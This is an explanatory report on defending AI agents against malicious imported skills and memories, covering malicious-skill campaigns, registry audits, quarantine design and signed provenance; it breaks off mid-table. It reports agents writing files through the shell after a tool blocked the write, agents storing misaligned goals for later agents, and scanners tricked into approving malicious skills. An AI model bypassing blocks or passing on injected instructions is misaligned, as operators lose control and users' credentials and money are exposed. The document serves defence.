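# Quarantine, signed provenance and sandbox tests for skills and memories that AI agents import

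## What agents import from one another, and the harm it has done

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running shell commands, reading and writing files, browsing the web or sending email. People extend their agents with outside material, mostly skills and memory entries. A skill is a directory of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms. A memory entry is a stored statement or record that an agent can retrieve in later sessions, such as a note that a customer prefers email to phone calls. An import is a skill or memory entry that comes from outside the receiving agent's own trusted setup. Its author may be a stranger on a public marketplace, a business partner or another agent.

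Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the skill format for Claude models in October 2025. By early February 2026, security researchers had found more than 300 malicious skills on a single marketplace. Most of the available defences have long been used in distributing ordinary software: quarantining the import, checking who signed it, inspecting it, testing it in a sandbox, and then granting it only the access it needs. It is less clear whether they work for agents, because much of what agents import is prose that they act on.

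### How skills and memories reach the model

A language model works from its context, which includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of tool calls and any other text the surrounding software supplies. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* documents a coding agent that starts every session with a fresh context and carries knowledge between sessions only in saved files. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which memory keeps an agent's state outside the model and skills keep its know-how there. Anyone who can write to those stores can therefore change what the agent does without changing the model.

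An agent loads a skill in stages. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description followed by the instructions. Scripts and reference files are optional. At start-up, the agent's software places the name and description of every installed skill in the context, using about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, it reads all of SKILL.md and opens the reference files only when it needs them. The description can be up to 1,024 characters long, so whoever writes an installed skill can put a short paragraph into the context of every session, even those in which the agent never uses the skill.

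According to Anthropic, Claude can run a script bundled with a skill without loading the script into its context. This saves space, but it also means a model can execute code it has never read. The script runs with the agent's privileges, which on a personal computer are often the user's own, with access to files, saved passwords and logged-in accounts. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so whoever wrote an installed skill can act through the agent's authenticated sessions.

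Agents often reread memories long after anyone remembers where they came from. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes software that instructs the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The model then opens the files that seem relevant to the task. Most entries in such a directory are the agent's own notes, but importing someone else's is already a consumer feature. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, announced that Google's Gemini app would import memories from rival assistants. The user pastes a prompt from Google into the old assistant, which summarizes what it has stored about the user, and then pastes that summary into Gemini. Gemini then starts its conversations from statements that another company's model wrote.

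All of this reaches the model as text, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model then follows as if it were an instruction. A sentence on a web page that orders the agent to forward a file is suspicious in itself. But SKILL.md normally contains instructions, so checking for them doesn't help. Someone has to judge whether the user would want them.

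With memories, the problem is more that agents trust them too easily. *AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark that planted harmful entries in agents' memories and then gave the agents ordinary tasks, found that most of the tested models rarely examined stored entries as carefully as new outside input. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception, and the leading companies have released stronger models since, so the result may not hold for the best current agents.

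### ClawHavoc

The marketplace with the 300 malicious skills was ClawHub, which distributes skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, stock-price tools and software updaters. Their documentation listed a "prerequisite" for the user to install first, which was malware. On Apple computers it was Atomic Stealer, a commercial program that collects system passwords, browser data, chat logs, login keys for remote machines and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

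VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined the same marketplace. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with many antivirus engines, traced 314 skills to one publisher and judged all of them malicious. No engine had flagged the skill it analyzed in detail, because the package contained almost no code. The harm came from a written instruction to fetch something else. VirusTotal also found many skills that handled passwords carelessly or had far wider permissions than the job required, and it distinguished these from skills that were meant to do harm.

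The damage from the campaign is hard to estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* put the downloads of that one publisher's skills at almost 7,000, but not every download means a victim, because a user still had to follow the instruction. Download counts are also unreliable. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly had earlier deliberately inflated the count of a demonstration skill, and many real users then downloaded it. Neither Koi nor VirusTotal estimates how many people lost anything.

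ClawHavoc is also weaker evidence about agents than it first appears, because its trick targeted the user at least as much as the model. Paul McCarty, who independently counted 386 malicious skills on ClawHub, stressed that the attackers needed no technical exploit, only social engineering and a marketplace that reviewed nothing before publication. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found a fake prerequisite in 607 of them (86.3%) and classed most of the sample as familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new setting. It warns that such a collection reflects a few large campaigns. Catching nearly all of these skills therefore mostly shows that a scanner can detect fake prerequisites.

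OpenClaw's developers responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on upload. According to The Hacker News (2026), the system first computes a hash of the skill, compares it with the hashes of known files, and sends the skill for a full scan if there is no match. A hash is a short, fixed-length value calculated from a file's bytes. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same one. The scanning did not end the problem. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on a family of skills with 1.7 million downloads, part of a wave of attacks in which attackers added the malicious code only after publication.

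### The audit of 98,380 skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more careful count in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills from public code repositories. They did not collect skills from ClawHub. They narrowed the set in three steps to find out how many skills were deliberately malicious rather than merely risky-looking.

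The researchers began with a static check, which examines a skill without running it. The check searched scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to read the prose, and flagged 4,287 skills. The researchers then ran each of these in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program's actions cannot reach anything real. The sandbox contained fake passwords and keys as bait, recorded network traffic and file changes, and stopped each run after 60 seconds. In 762 cases the recording showed something notable, such as bait credentials leaving the machine. Two researchers reviewed these cases separately and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, counting a skill only when both judged malice at least probable. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with sensitive functions, such as password managers and penetration-testing utilities. The registries removed all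 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

The 157 skills confirmed as malicious make up 0.16% of the collection, which Liu and colleagues call a lower bound. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run in the sandbox. The researchers also re-examined by hand a sample of 413 skills that had been run there but not confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9% were attacks that unfold only over several sessions. If the sample is representative, the sandbox missed roughly 80 malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds, so it is unknown what those skills would have done later.

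The researchers labelled 632 separate flaws in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in executable code. A single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the confirmed skills.

Later in the spring *MalSkills* (2026) reported a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries, ClawHub included, with 400 confirmed as malicious by manual review. Side by side, the shares differ by a factor of more than 70:

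| Scan | Registries | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, March 2026 | seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |

Some of the gap comes from differences in method. Liu and colleagues required observed behaviour, while some counts treat copies as separate skills. *Technical Report* (2026), another scan of ClawHub, counts a malicious skill again whenever someone republishes it under a new name or author. But most of the gap probably comes from who happened to be uploading to each registry. When one actor can publish 300 near-identical skills, the share of malicious skills in a registry mostly reflects how much a handful of people have uploaded, so users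 can't judge the risk of the next skill from any single percentage.

Given this concentration, banning a few publishers would help, but a banned publisher could be back within days. At the time of ClawHavoc, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish on ClawHub (The Hacker News, 2026). A list of known bad publishers is of little use when they can easily return under new names, and this is the main argument for admitting only imports whose origin the receiver can verify.

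### Three sources of bad imports

Verifying the origin means different things depending on how the import went bad, and there are three cases.

Some publishers intend to do harm. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the attackers in that incident registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded disguised skills in bulk. A malicious publisher can also be an agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers experiments by Das and colleagues in which agents with deliberately misaligned goals stored those goals for a later agent to pursue. In some cases, they did so through shared files after the researchers had switched off the memory interface.

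An honest publisher can also lose control of an account. Someone who steals a password or a key can publish in the victim's name and exploit the victim's reputation. Signatures matter most in this case. In a public-key signature scheme, the publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The publisher computes a signature from the private key and a hash of the file, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A thief who has only the account password cannot produce that signature, but a thief who has the private key can produce one that passes the check.

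The hardest case is a poisoned but honest agent, which passes on malicious content in good faith. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a proposal for a safer memory system, distinguishes an agent that writes false entries on purpose from one that processes malicious outside data and stores the result as trusted memory. The poisoned agent belongs to an honest operator, has a clean record and signs with its own uncompromised key. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory setting, an outsider persuaded one agent to adopt a set of rules linked from its memory, and the agent later shared them with another agent without being prompted. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same route through shared stores, where a poisoned private memory can influence an agent that never saw the original attack. It also warns that an agent may copy a bad skill's pattern into new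 skills it writes.

Malicious publishers have attacked real users at scale. The evidence on poisoned agents comes mainly from experiments and demonstrations, which show that this kind of attack works but not how often anyone uses it.

### Two imports from a supplier

In an invented example, agent A works in the accounts department of a manufacturer, where it reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. Agent B keeps the books of one of the manufacturer's suppliers. B offers A two imports. One is a skill called "invoice-reader", with a SKILL.md that explains how to process the supplier's invoices, a script that extracts the amounts and account numbers, and a reference file that lists the invoice formats. The other is a memory entry: the supplier's bank account has a new number, and payments to it are pre-approved.

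Suppose A's software accepts both without checking them. From the next session on, A's context includes the skill's description. When an invoice arrives, A reads the instructions and runs the script, which has the same access to the company's mailbox and payment system as A. A then retrieves the memory entry and sends the money to the new account.

This may be legitimate, since suppliers do change banks. But B's operator may be a fraudster, a thief may have taken over the supplier's account, or B may have read a forged email about a new bank account and stored it as a fact. A could receive the same memory, word for word, in all four situations, so it can't tell them apart by reading the memory carefully. The entry also combines a factual claim about the new account number, which may be true or false, with permission to spend the manufacturer's money, which the supplier's agent has no authority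 to give even if the number is correct.

A more cautious system would take the two imports through six steps:

1. Quarantine: the system stores the skill and the memory entry where nothing can execute them and where neither can enter the working agent's context.
2. Signature check: it verifies that a key it already accepts as the supplier's signed exactly these bytes, and refuses the imports if not.
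3. Static check: it examines the instructions, the script, the reference file and the memory text without running anything.
4. Sandbox test: it lets a separate test agent use "invoice-reader" on made-up invoices, with fake secrets within reach, and records what happens.
5. Activation with limited permissions: it makes the skill available to A, with leave to read the invoice folder, say, but not to contact outside hosts or release payments.
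6. Renewed checks: it repeats the examination when the supplier sends a new version or when anything the skill depends on changes, and withdraws the skill if the approval no longer holds.

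## Quarantine as a state in which an import is neither run nor read

Antivirus software quarantines a suspicious file by moving it to a place where nothing will run it. An AI agent needs a stricter quarantine because its model also reads files, and reading the wrong one can be enough to do harm. The system therefore stores a quarantined skill or memory entry but lets nothing run it and keeps it out of the working agent's context. The working agent is the one doing the real job, rather than one used for testing.

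### Five conditions

An import is in quarantine only if five conditions hold, and different software enforces each of them:

1. No install script runs. The program that fetches the import writes its bytes to disk and does nothing else with them.
2. No interpreter can find the files. The operating system enforces this, for instance by giving the quarantine folder to a separate user account or by leaving it out of the container in which the agent runs.
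3. No skill index lists the import. This is the job of the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context and carries out its tool calls.
4. No memory search returns it. The memory store enforces this, most simply by keeping quarantined entries in a separate database.
5. The files lie outside every directory that the agent loads at start-up. The operator decides this when choosing where the quarantine folder goes.

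Keeping quarantined memory entries in a separate database also prevents them from displacing real memories in search results. If both share an index and the software picks the five best matches before it filters out quarantined entries, those entries can take some of the five places and leave fewer real memories in the results.

Keeping an import's files out of the folders an agent loads is difficult because the agent may load from many places. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads skills from the folder where it starts and from every parent folder up to the top of the project. It loads more from subfolders as it works in them, and it follows links to folders elsewhere on the disk. It also watches its skill folders, so a skill added during a session becomes available without a restart. If an installer unpacks an import into one of these folders before checking it, the agent can use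 the import before the check is done.

Invoking a Claude Code skill just to see what it does can also run code from it. The skill's text may contain shell commands, which Claude Code runs and replaces with their output before the model sees the text. Administrators can switch this off for skills from users, projects and plugins. A skill with an unreadable header is not safe either, because Claude Code still loads its body and a user can still invoke it by name.

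Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, quarantines skills that users install from online registries. *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026), by MolTrust, a company that sells identity checks for agents, traces the steps in the source code. Hermes fetches the skill into a quarantine folder, scans it and applies a policy to the result. It then either installs the skill or deletes the quarantined copy and logs the event.

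Skills that arrive inside a project's own files get weaker treatment. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes scans them before indexing them. If the verdict is "dangerous", Hermes leaves the skill out of the index and the commands and refuses to load it by name. But the files stay in the project folder, where the agent works. Agent Skills' guide for agent developers describes the simplest way to load a skill, in which the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool. An agent with such a tool could presumably still read the blocked skill this way. Nous Research calls this quarantine, but by the definition above it only hides the skill.

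### Why the agent can't guard its own quarantine

An instruction never to open the quarantine folder may not keep the agent out. In 1972 the security researcher James Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that controls access: nothing can bypass it, nothing under its control can alter it, and it is small and simple enough for someone to verify. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, judge that a rule in the prompt meets none of them. The model may ignore the rule, other text in the context can override it, and nobody can verify what a neural network will do with it.

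A rule in one of the agent's tools is better, but it covers only that tool. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the agent's workspace, but a shell command could still make them. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell without any attacker involved, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. An agent that can't find the skill it needs for an invoice might similarly work around a block to look for it.

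In their most permissive mode, all three agents could also edit their own settings files. Li and colleagues did not test whether the programs then adopted the changes, but a quarantine whose location depends on such a file is risky. More open-ended personal agents have a similar weakness. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found that OpenClaw and three similar agents all enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. The operating system, or a service that runs under a different account, therefore has to enforce the quarantine.

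### Who may move an import forward

An import passes through up to five states: received, quarantined, approved, active and revoked. A sensible division of powers looks like this:

| Transition | Who may trigger it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| received to quarantined | the fetching program, automatically | It computes a hash of the bytes and stores them in quarantine |
| quarantined to approved | a person or checking service separate from the working agent | The reviewer records an approval for that exact hash |
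| approved to active | the operator, or a policy the operator wrote | The harness compares the hash again and makes the import available with set permissions |
| active to revoked | the operator or the checking service, or automatically if the hash changes | The harness withdraws the import and its permissions |
| revoked to quarantined | the operator | The review starts again from the beginning |

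An import that fails its review stays in quarantine until someone deletes it. Approval and activation are separate decisions, so the manufacturer might approve "invoice-reader" once for the whole company and activate it only for agent A.

The working agent triggers none of these transitions. It can ask for an import, but if it could also approve one, anybody who hijacked it could too. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, build an agent runtime of that name around this separation of duties. An L3M agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but only a human can approve it for use. The approval is a hash covering the file, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls. L3M stores the hash where no agent session can write, and any later edit voids the approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes the same for skills: a skill that passes its tests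 is approved only under the manifest hash that the operator tested. (The manifest is the file that lists a skill's contents, signer, version and requested permissions.)

The second hash comparison, at activation, matters because a skill can change between review and use. Agent Skills mentions that a harness may reread a skill's body each time the model loads it, which picks up any edits made in between. This is convenient for skill authors, but in a system with quarantine it would let in unreviewed text under an old approval unless the harness checks the hash on every load.

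Hermes has a more modest version of the approval step, a setting, off by default, that holds every skill change the agent makes until a person approves or rejects it. Nous Research notes that the agent can modify or delete any skill, including those in shared folders if its process has write access. With the setting off, an agent could therefore rewrite a skill that somebody had already reviewed.

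*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) finds four kinds of review gate in existing systems, most of which vet skills an agent wrote itself: automated tests in a sandbox, a second model acting as judge, formal proofs that a skill obeys certain rules, and human review. Human review can be lax. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Hermes also shortens the list of changes it displays in a chat app, so someone who approves from a phone may not have seen all of them.

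Withdrawing an import is less risky than admitting one, so more parties could be allowed to withdraw imports. The main drawback is that a hijacked agent might withdraw a useful one.

### Sandboxes, blocklists and warning labels

Unlike quarantine, a sandbox runs the import. The system can use both by copying a quarantined skill into a sandbox, then testing and deleting the copy while the original stays in quarantine.

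Quarantine holds every import that nobody has approved. A blocklist would let in any file not on the list, including a slightly altered copy of a known bad file.

A warning label marks text as coming from an untrusted source, but the model still reads the text and may follow it. Li and colleagues count such markings among the defences that fail all three of Anderson's requirements. L3M marks tool output this way, but Eisenach and colleagues state that they do not treat the marking as a security boundary.

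### How quarantined text gets out

An agent's import can do harm without being executed, whereas it is usually reasonable to assume that ordinary software has done no harm if nobody has run it. Pirch and colleagues point out that most skills are descriptions of how to reach a goal rather than programs, and that the model decides while working which tools to call. A memory entry never executes, so the false bank account from the supplier does its damage when A reads the entry and treats it as true. Quarantine therefore depends on whether the text can reach the model by any route, and a careful designer could easily miss some routes.

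The model normally sees a skill's one-line description from the start of every session, so a harness that lists quarantined skills as "awaiting approval" has already let the model read part of them. Removing the descriptions helps, but the model would still read the names, which the skills' authors also chose. Agent Skills advises developers to leave unavailable skills out of the list entirely instead of listing them and refusing to load them, because the model would otherwise waste turns trying. The advice is just as good for security.

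Claude Code has a header field that removes a skill from the model's context, but a quarantine can't depend on it because the skill's author writes the header. Claude Code also has a user-side setting that does the same thing, which would work for skills outside plugins if the agent cannot edit the settings. If A needs to know that something is waiting, the harness can write its own message, such as "import 17 is awaiting review", using a number that the harness assigned.

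Error messages are easier to overlook. An operating system reports failures to its own components as codes, but Li and colleagues note that a failed tool call in an agent returns ordinary text, which the model then reads. Many parsers quote any line they cannot understand. If A's software tries to parse a malformed header in "invoice-reader", the error message can therefore put text written by the skill's author into A's context, even though the skill never loaded. The solution is to return a fixed code to the agent and send the details to a log that only people and the checking service can open. File names need the same care because they also come from the import's author and often appear in error messages.

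Copies of an import's text can also remain readable outside quarantine. In experiments by Li and colleagues, deleting a note from an agent's memory left its text in the session transcript. Web content that an agent had fetched was still in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. All three coding agents reload the transcript when a user resumes a session. A scanner's report that quotes a suspicious passage is also a readable copy if the agent can search the folder that contains the report.

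Agents summarize long conversations and memories to save space, and Pirch and colleagues warn that this can make injected text permanent. Claude Code is designed to keep up to the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill when it summarizes a conversation. This helps a good skill keep working in a long session. But if an operator moves an active skill back into quarantine, its instructions remain in any session that has already loaded them, so the operator has to end those sessions and not resume them.

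A simple rule covers all these copies: whatever quotes or summarises a quarantined text stays in quarantine as well.

### The reviewer's problem

A person or a model has to examine an import before it can leave quarantine. If a model does this, it reads the text into its own context, and the text may persuade it to approve the import or make it misuse any tools it has.

In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes its own tests, in which explanatory text inside a malicious skill led model-based scanners to classify the skill as safe.

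Taking away the reviewer's tools removes most of the danger from hijacking, but a hijacked reviewer can still give a wrong verdict. L3M uses a reviewer without tools to judge risky actions by other agents, and treats an action as unsafe if the reviewer gives no clear verdict or doesn't respond. Eisenach and colleagues still regard the reviewer as an extra layer and rely on the agent's permissions to limit the damage.

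Li and colleagues looked at similar reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both reviewers blocked the action in every test where the underlying model returned no usable reply. But both received text written by the agent under review, and Codex CLI stored its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent could change. Li and colleagues did not try to trick either reviewer, so the tests don't show how easily one would approve something harmful.

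In current products, having a subagent (a second agent started for a single task) read the import doesn't isolate much. Li and colleagues tested whether subagents could write outside the workspace, and in all 45 runs a subagent could do so exactly when its parent could. Subagents also typically report back with a free-text summary, where a hijacked one could include the attacker's instruction. To read imports safely, a subagent needs fewer permissions than its parent and an answer format more restricted than free text.

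### L3M's quarantined reader

Eisenach and colleagues describe such a reader for an agent that sorts bug reports. Anyone can write a bug report, so one of them might contain an instruction aimed at the agent. The reader works as follows:

1. The sorting agent calls a small program instead of opening the report. L3M has checked this program when loading it, and the program can use only permissions that the agent already holds.
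2. The program fetches the page with the report and starts a fresh subagent. The subagent has no access to the project's files or to the network.
3. The program gives the subagent the page and one fixed question: does this report a regression in the parser? (A regression is a fault in something that used to work.)
4. It accepts three replies, "yes", "no" and "unclear". It turns anything else into "unclear", including a crash or a reply that takes too long.
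5. It passes that one word to the sorting agent, and L3M discards the subagent.

The design assumes that the attack succeeds and that the subagent does whatever the page tells it to do. The subagent still has nothing worth stealing or misusing, and it can only choose which of three words comes out. Information theory puts a number on this. If *P* is the page and *W* is the word, then

I(*P*; *W*) ≤ H(*W*) ≤ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

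Here I(*P*; *W*) is the information that the word carries about the page, and H(*W*) is the entropy of the word, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is highest when all the possible words are equally likely, so its maximum is log₂ 3 bits for three words and log₂ *N* bits for *N* words. Even 256 possible words would let through at most eight bits, while a free-text summary has a much higher limit.

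The bound holds only if the question and the permitted replies are fixed before anyone reads the page, because replies containing phrases from the page would carry information of their own. The timing of the call must also reveal nothing. If the sorting agent can measure the delay, a hijacked subagent could send it a signal beyond the three words by answering quickly or slowly. The program could prevent this by always replying after the same interval.

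The limit applies to each call separately, so ten questions about the same page allow up to about 16 bits, or 59,049 different series of answers. The protection is also lost if the sorting agent reads the page some other way, such as by fetching it itself. L3M provides the parts for the quarantined reader but doesn't force anyone to use it. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on coding tasks and measured the cost of its reviews, but they report no experiment with the quarantined reader.

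The harder limitation is that an attacker may need to control only a small amount of information. Suppose the system uses this method on "invoice-reader" and asks whether its instructions tell the agent to contact an outside host. The answer can't carry any sentence from the skill to A, but a hijacked reader can still answer "no". If "no" means approval, that one word is enough to admit a malicious skill. The answer should therefore be able to hold an import back but not approve it. "Yes" or "unclear" would send the skill to a person, and "no" would leave it in quarantine with its other checks still to pass.

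## Signed provenance and the refusal of forged imports

An import's provenance is the record of who made it, from what, and by which steps. A small program can check this record by comparing hashes and verifying a signature, without a model reading the import, and nothing written in the import can influence the result. This makes provenance a good first check in quarantine.

A skill is a directory, so one signature has to cover the whole directory. If each file were signed separately, someone who couldn't alter a file unnoticed might still add one, delete one or swap the names of two.

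### Signing and verifying "invoice-reader"

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a signing format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025. It was meant for AI models, which, like skills, consist of many files that belong together. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe its core as a list of every file's hash and a signature over that list. NVIDIA now uses the same format for the skills it publishes, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

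Suppose the supplier from the running example publishes version 1.4 of "invoice-reader" this way. Besides the instructions, script and reference file, the directory holds a manifest, which also gives the skill's name. A SHA-256 hash, the usual kind, has 64 hexadecimal digits. The invented ones here show only the first four:

| Path | Hash |
|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 3b07… |
| manifest.json | e6d2… |
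| references/formats.md | 7c1e… |
| scripts/extract.py | a94f… |

The supplier signs, and the manufacturer verifies, as follows:

1. The supplier's signing program computes the hash of every file in the directory.
2. It writes the paths and hashes into a list in a fixed order, here sorted by path. Without a fixed order, the same four files could produce different lists and the signature would fail for no reason. The paths are in the list so that nobody can swap the contents of two files.
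3. It signs the list with the supplier's private key and saves the result as a separate file, skill.oms.sig, at the top of the directory. The signature can't cover its own file, so the list leaves that one out.
4. When the skill reaches the manufacturer's quarantine, the verifier hashes the files again and builds its own list.
5. It checks the signature on the supplier's list and compares the two lists.
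6. It checks that the signing key belongs to someone the manufacturer has decided to accept.
7. If any of this fails, it refuses the skill.

The supplier's list is *L* = ((*p*₁, *h*(*f*₁)), …, (*p*ₙ, *h*(*f*ₙ))), where *pᵢ* is the path of file *fᵢ* and *h* is the hash function. The signature is *s* = Sign(*k*, *L*), where *k* is the private key. The verifier computes a list *L*′ from the files it received and accepts them only if *L*′ = *L* and Verify(*K*, *L*, *s*) succeeds for an accepted public key *K*. To get a changed script accepted, an attacker would need to find a different script with the same hash or sign a new list without *k*, both of which should be infeasible.

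Step 6 depends on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a certain party. The supplier's head office might hold a root key and use it to certify the key that its bookkeeping department uses to sign skills. The verifier follows this chain from the signature to the department's key and then to the root certificate. The root certificate has to be in the manufacturer's trust root, the fixed list of keys or certificates whose signatures its system accepts. The manufacturer must get the root certificate separately from the skill, for instance along with the supply contract, because a forger can easily make a certificate bearing the supplier's name and enclose it with the skill.

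NVIDIA keeps its root certificate in the same GitHub repository as its skills and tells users to download it from there. Anyone who gained write access to that repository could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together. The forged skill would then pass verification for a new user, though not for one who had saved the original certificate. An operator should download the certificate once, confirm it through some other channel, and store it where no agent can write.

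OMS also allows almost any kind of key, including company certificates, certificates that signers issue to themselves, and bare keys with no certificate. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates. An importer learns nothing from a label such as "OMS-signed" unless it also names the signer.

### Five deliveries that should fail

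Suppose the manufacturer already has version 1.4, and something goes wrong with the next delivery:

| What arrives | What the verifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The script, with one character changed | The hash of scripts/extract.py starts with 51c8, but the signed list has a94f | Refuse |
| An extra file, scripts/helper.py | The signed list doesn't contain this file | Refuse in strict mode, accept in lenient mode |
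| The skill without skill.oms.sig | There is nothing to verify | Refuse |
| The skill with a stranger's signature | The signature is valid, but the key doesn't lead to the trust root | Refuse |
| Version 1.2, with the supplier's original signature | Every hash and signature is correct | Accept, unless there is a version rule |

A missing signature has to count as a failure. If the software only displays a warning, an attacker who can't forge the signature can delete it instead.

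Verification settings matter most when a skill's directory contains a file that the signature doesn't cover. For production use, NVIDIA recommends strict verification, which fails if there is any such file. The sample commands in NVIDIA's catalogue and in its article introducing its verified skills include an option that turns this check off. Some reasons for using the option are innocent. For example, running a Python script often leaves cached files in its folder, and strict mode would then reject an unaltered skill. But a quarantined import hasn't run yet, so the system can use strict mode without this problem. Turning off the check is riskier for skills than for model weights because an agent may open or run any file it finds in the folder.

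The old version is a different problem, since the supplier did sign it. Suppose version 1.2 sometimes read the account number from the wrong line of an invoice and version 1.3 fixed this. Anyone with a copy of 1.2 can bring the fault back by sending it again, and it will still pass the signature check. The verifier needs to store the highest version number it has accepted and refuse anything lower. The version number has to be in a signed file, because otherwise the attacker could change it. In NVIDIA's case it can be on the skill card, which describes the skill's owner, purpose and risks. NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* tells publishers to make sure the version or signing identifier on the card matches the release.

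A version rule can't help with a first import because there is no earlier version to compare it with. The supplier would have to tell the manufacturer separately which version is current. The verifier should also check that the name in the manifest matches the name the operator requested, since the supplier's signature on some other skill would be just as valid.

All this works only if somebody verifies the signature. In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, publishers ask users, or their automated build systems, to do so before installation. The catalogue's quick-start instructions install a skill for the agent's next session but omit the verification command, which appears much further down the page. In a system with quarantine, the program that fetches the skill would automatically verify the quarantined copy, and the skill would be activated only if it passed.

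### Sigstore, in-toto and SLSA

A publisher who uses the same private key for years may lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing service that OMS supports, avoids this with keys that exist only for a few minutes:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which confirms the publisher's identity to Sigstore.
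3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the new public key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the list of hashes, enters the signature and certificate in a public log, and discards the private key.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone verifies the signature, so the verifier uses the time recorded in the log to confirm that the signature dates from the few minutes when the certificate was valid. It then compares the identity in the certificate with the expected one. The commands that Maruseac and colleagues give require the user to specify both the identity and the provider that confirmed it. This is essential because anyone with an email address can get a Sigstore certificate and use it to produce a valid signature.

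The log of signatures is public and designed so that nobody can quietly remove entries. The supplier can check it for signatures in its name that it never made. This doesn't stop a thief from signing something, and it helps only if the supplier checks the log.

A signature shows who vouches for the files but not how they were made. Another open standard, in-toto, defines a general format for signed statements about an artefact, each containing the artefact's hash and a claim about it. ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations* points out that an OMS signature is already a statement of this kind, and that two others could accompany it, one listing the artefact's components and one recording how it was built.

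SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what such a build record should contain and how far to trust it. The record identifies the source repository, the exact source version, and the build process. At the first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also prevent the project's own build steps from accessing the signing key.

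Skills are mostly text, so "building" one may just mean copying files out of a repository. The provenance record is still useful because it links the files to a source that other people can inspect. Checking it would expose a skill that a thief assembled on a laptop and published under a stolen password. If the thief first added malicious code to the real repository, the check wouldn't catch it, because the record would correctly list the trusted repository as the source.

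These tools are still changing. OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS* (July 2026) interviewed Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OMS project, and invited listeners to help the competing signature formats converge. NVIDIA calls its signing of skills a public experiment.

### Four premises between "signed" and "safe"

Successful verification establishes that someone with a certain private key signed exactly these bytes. People often go further and treat the skill as safe to activate. That conclusion needs four more premises:

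1. Nobody has stolen the key.
2. Its owner is the party the importer had in mind.
3. That party examined the contents.
4. The skill will behave as it did, or as it seemed it would, when that party examined it.

A real campaign in the second half of 2026 challenged all four. The security company AIR Security described it in a November 26 report, *TrojanPony*, which ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarizes in detail. An attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents such as Claude Code since July. The copies did the advertised job but also installed a program that steals passwords and access keys from Windows computers.

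AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware. Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* gives the breakdown:

| Kind of repository | Number |
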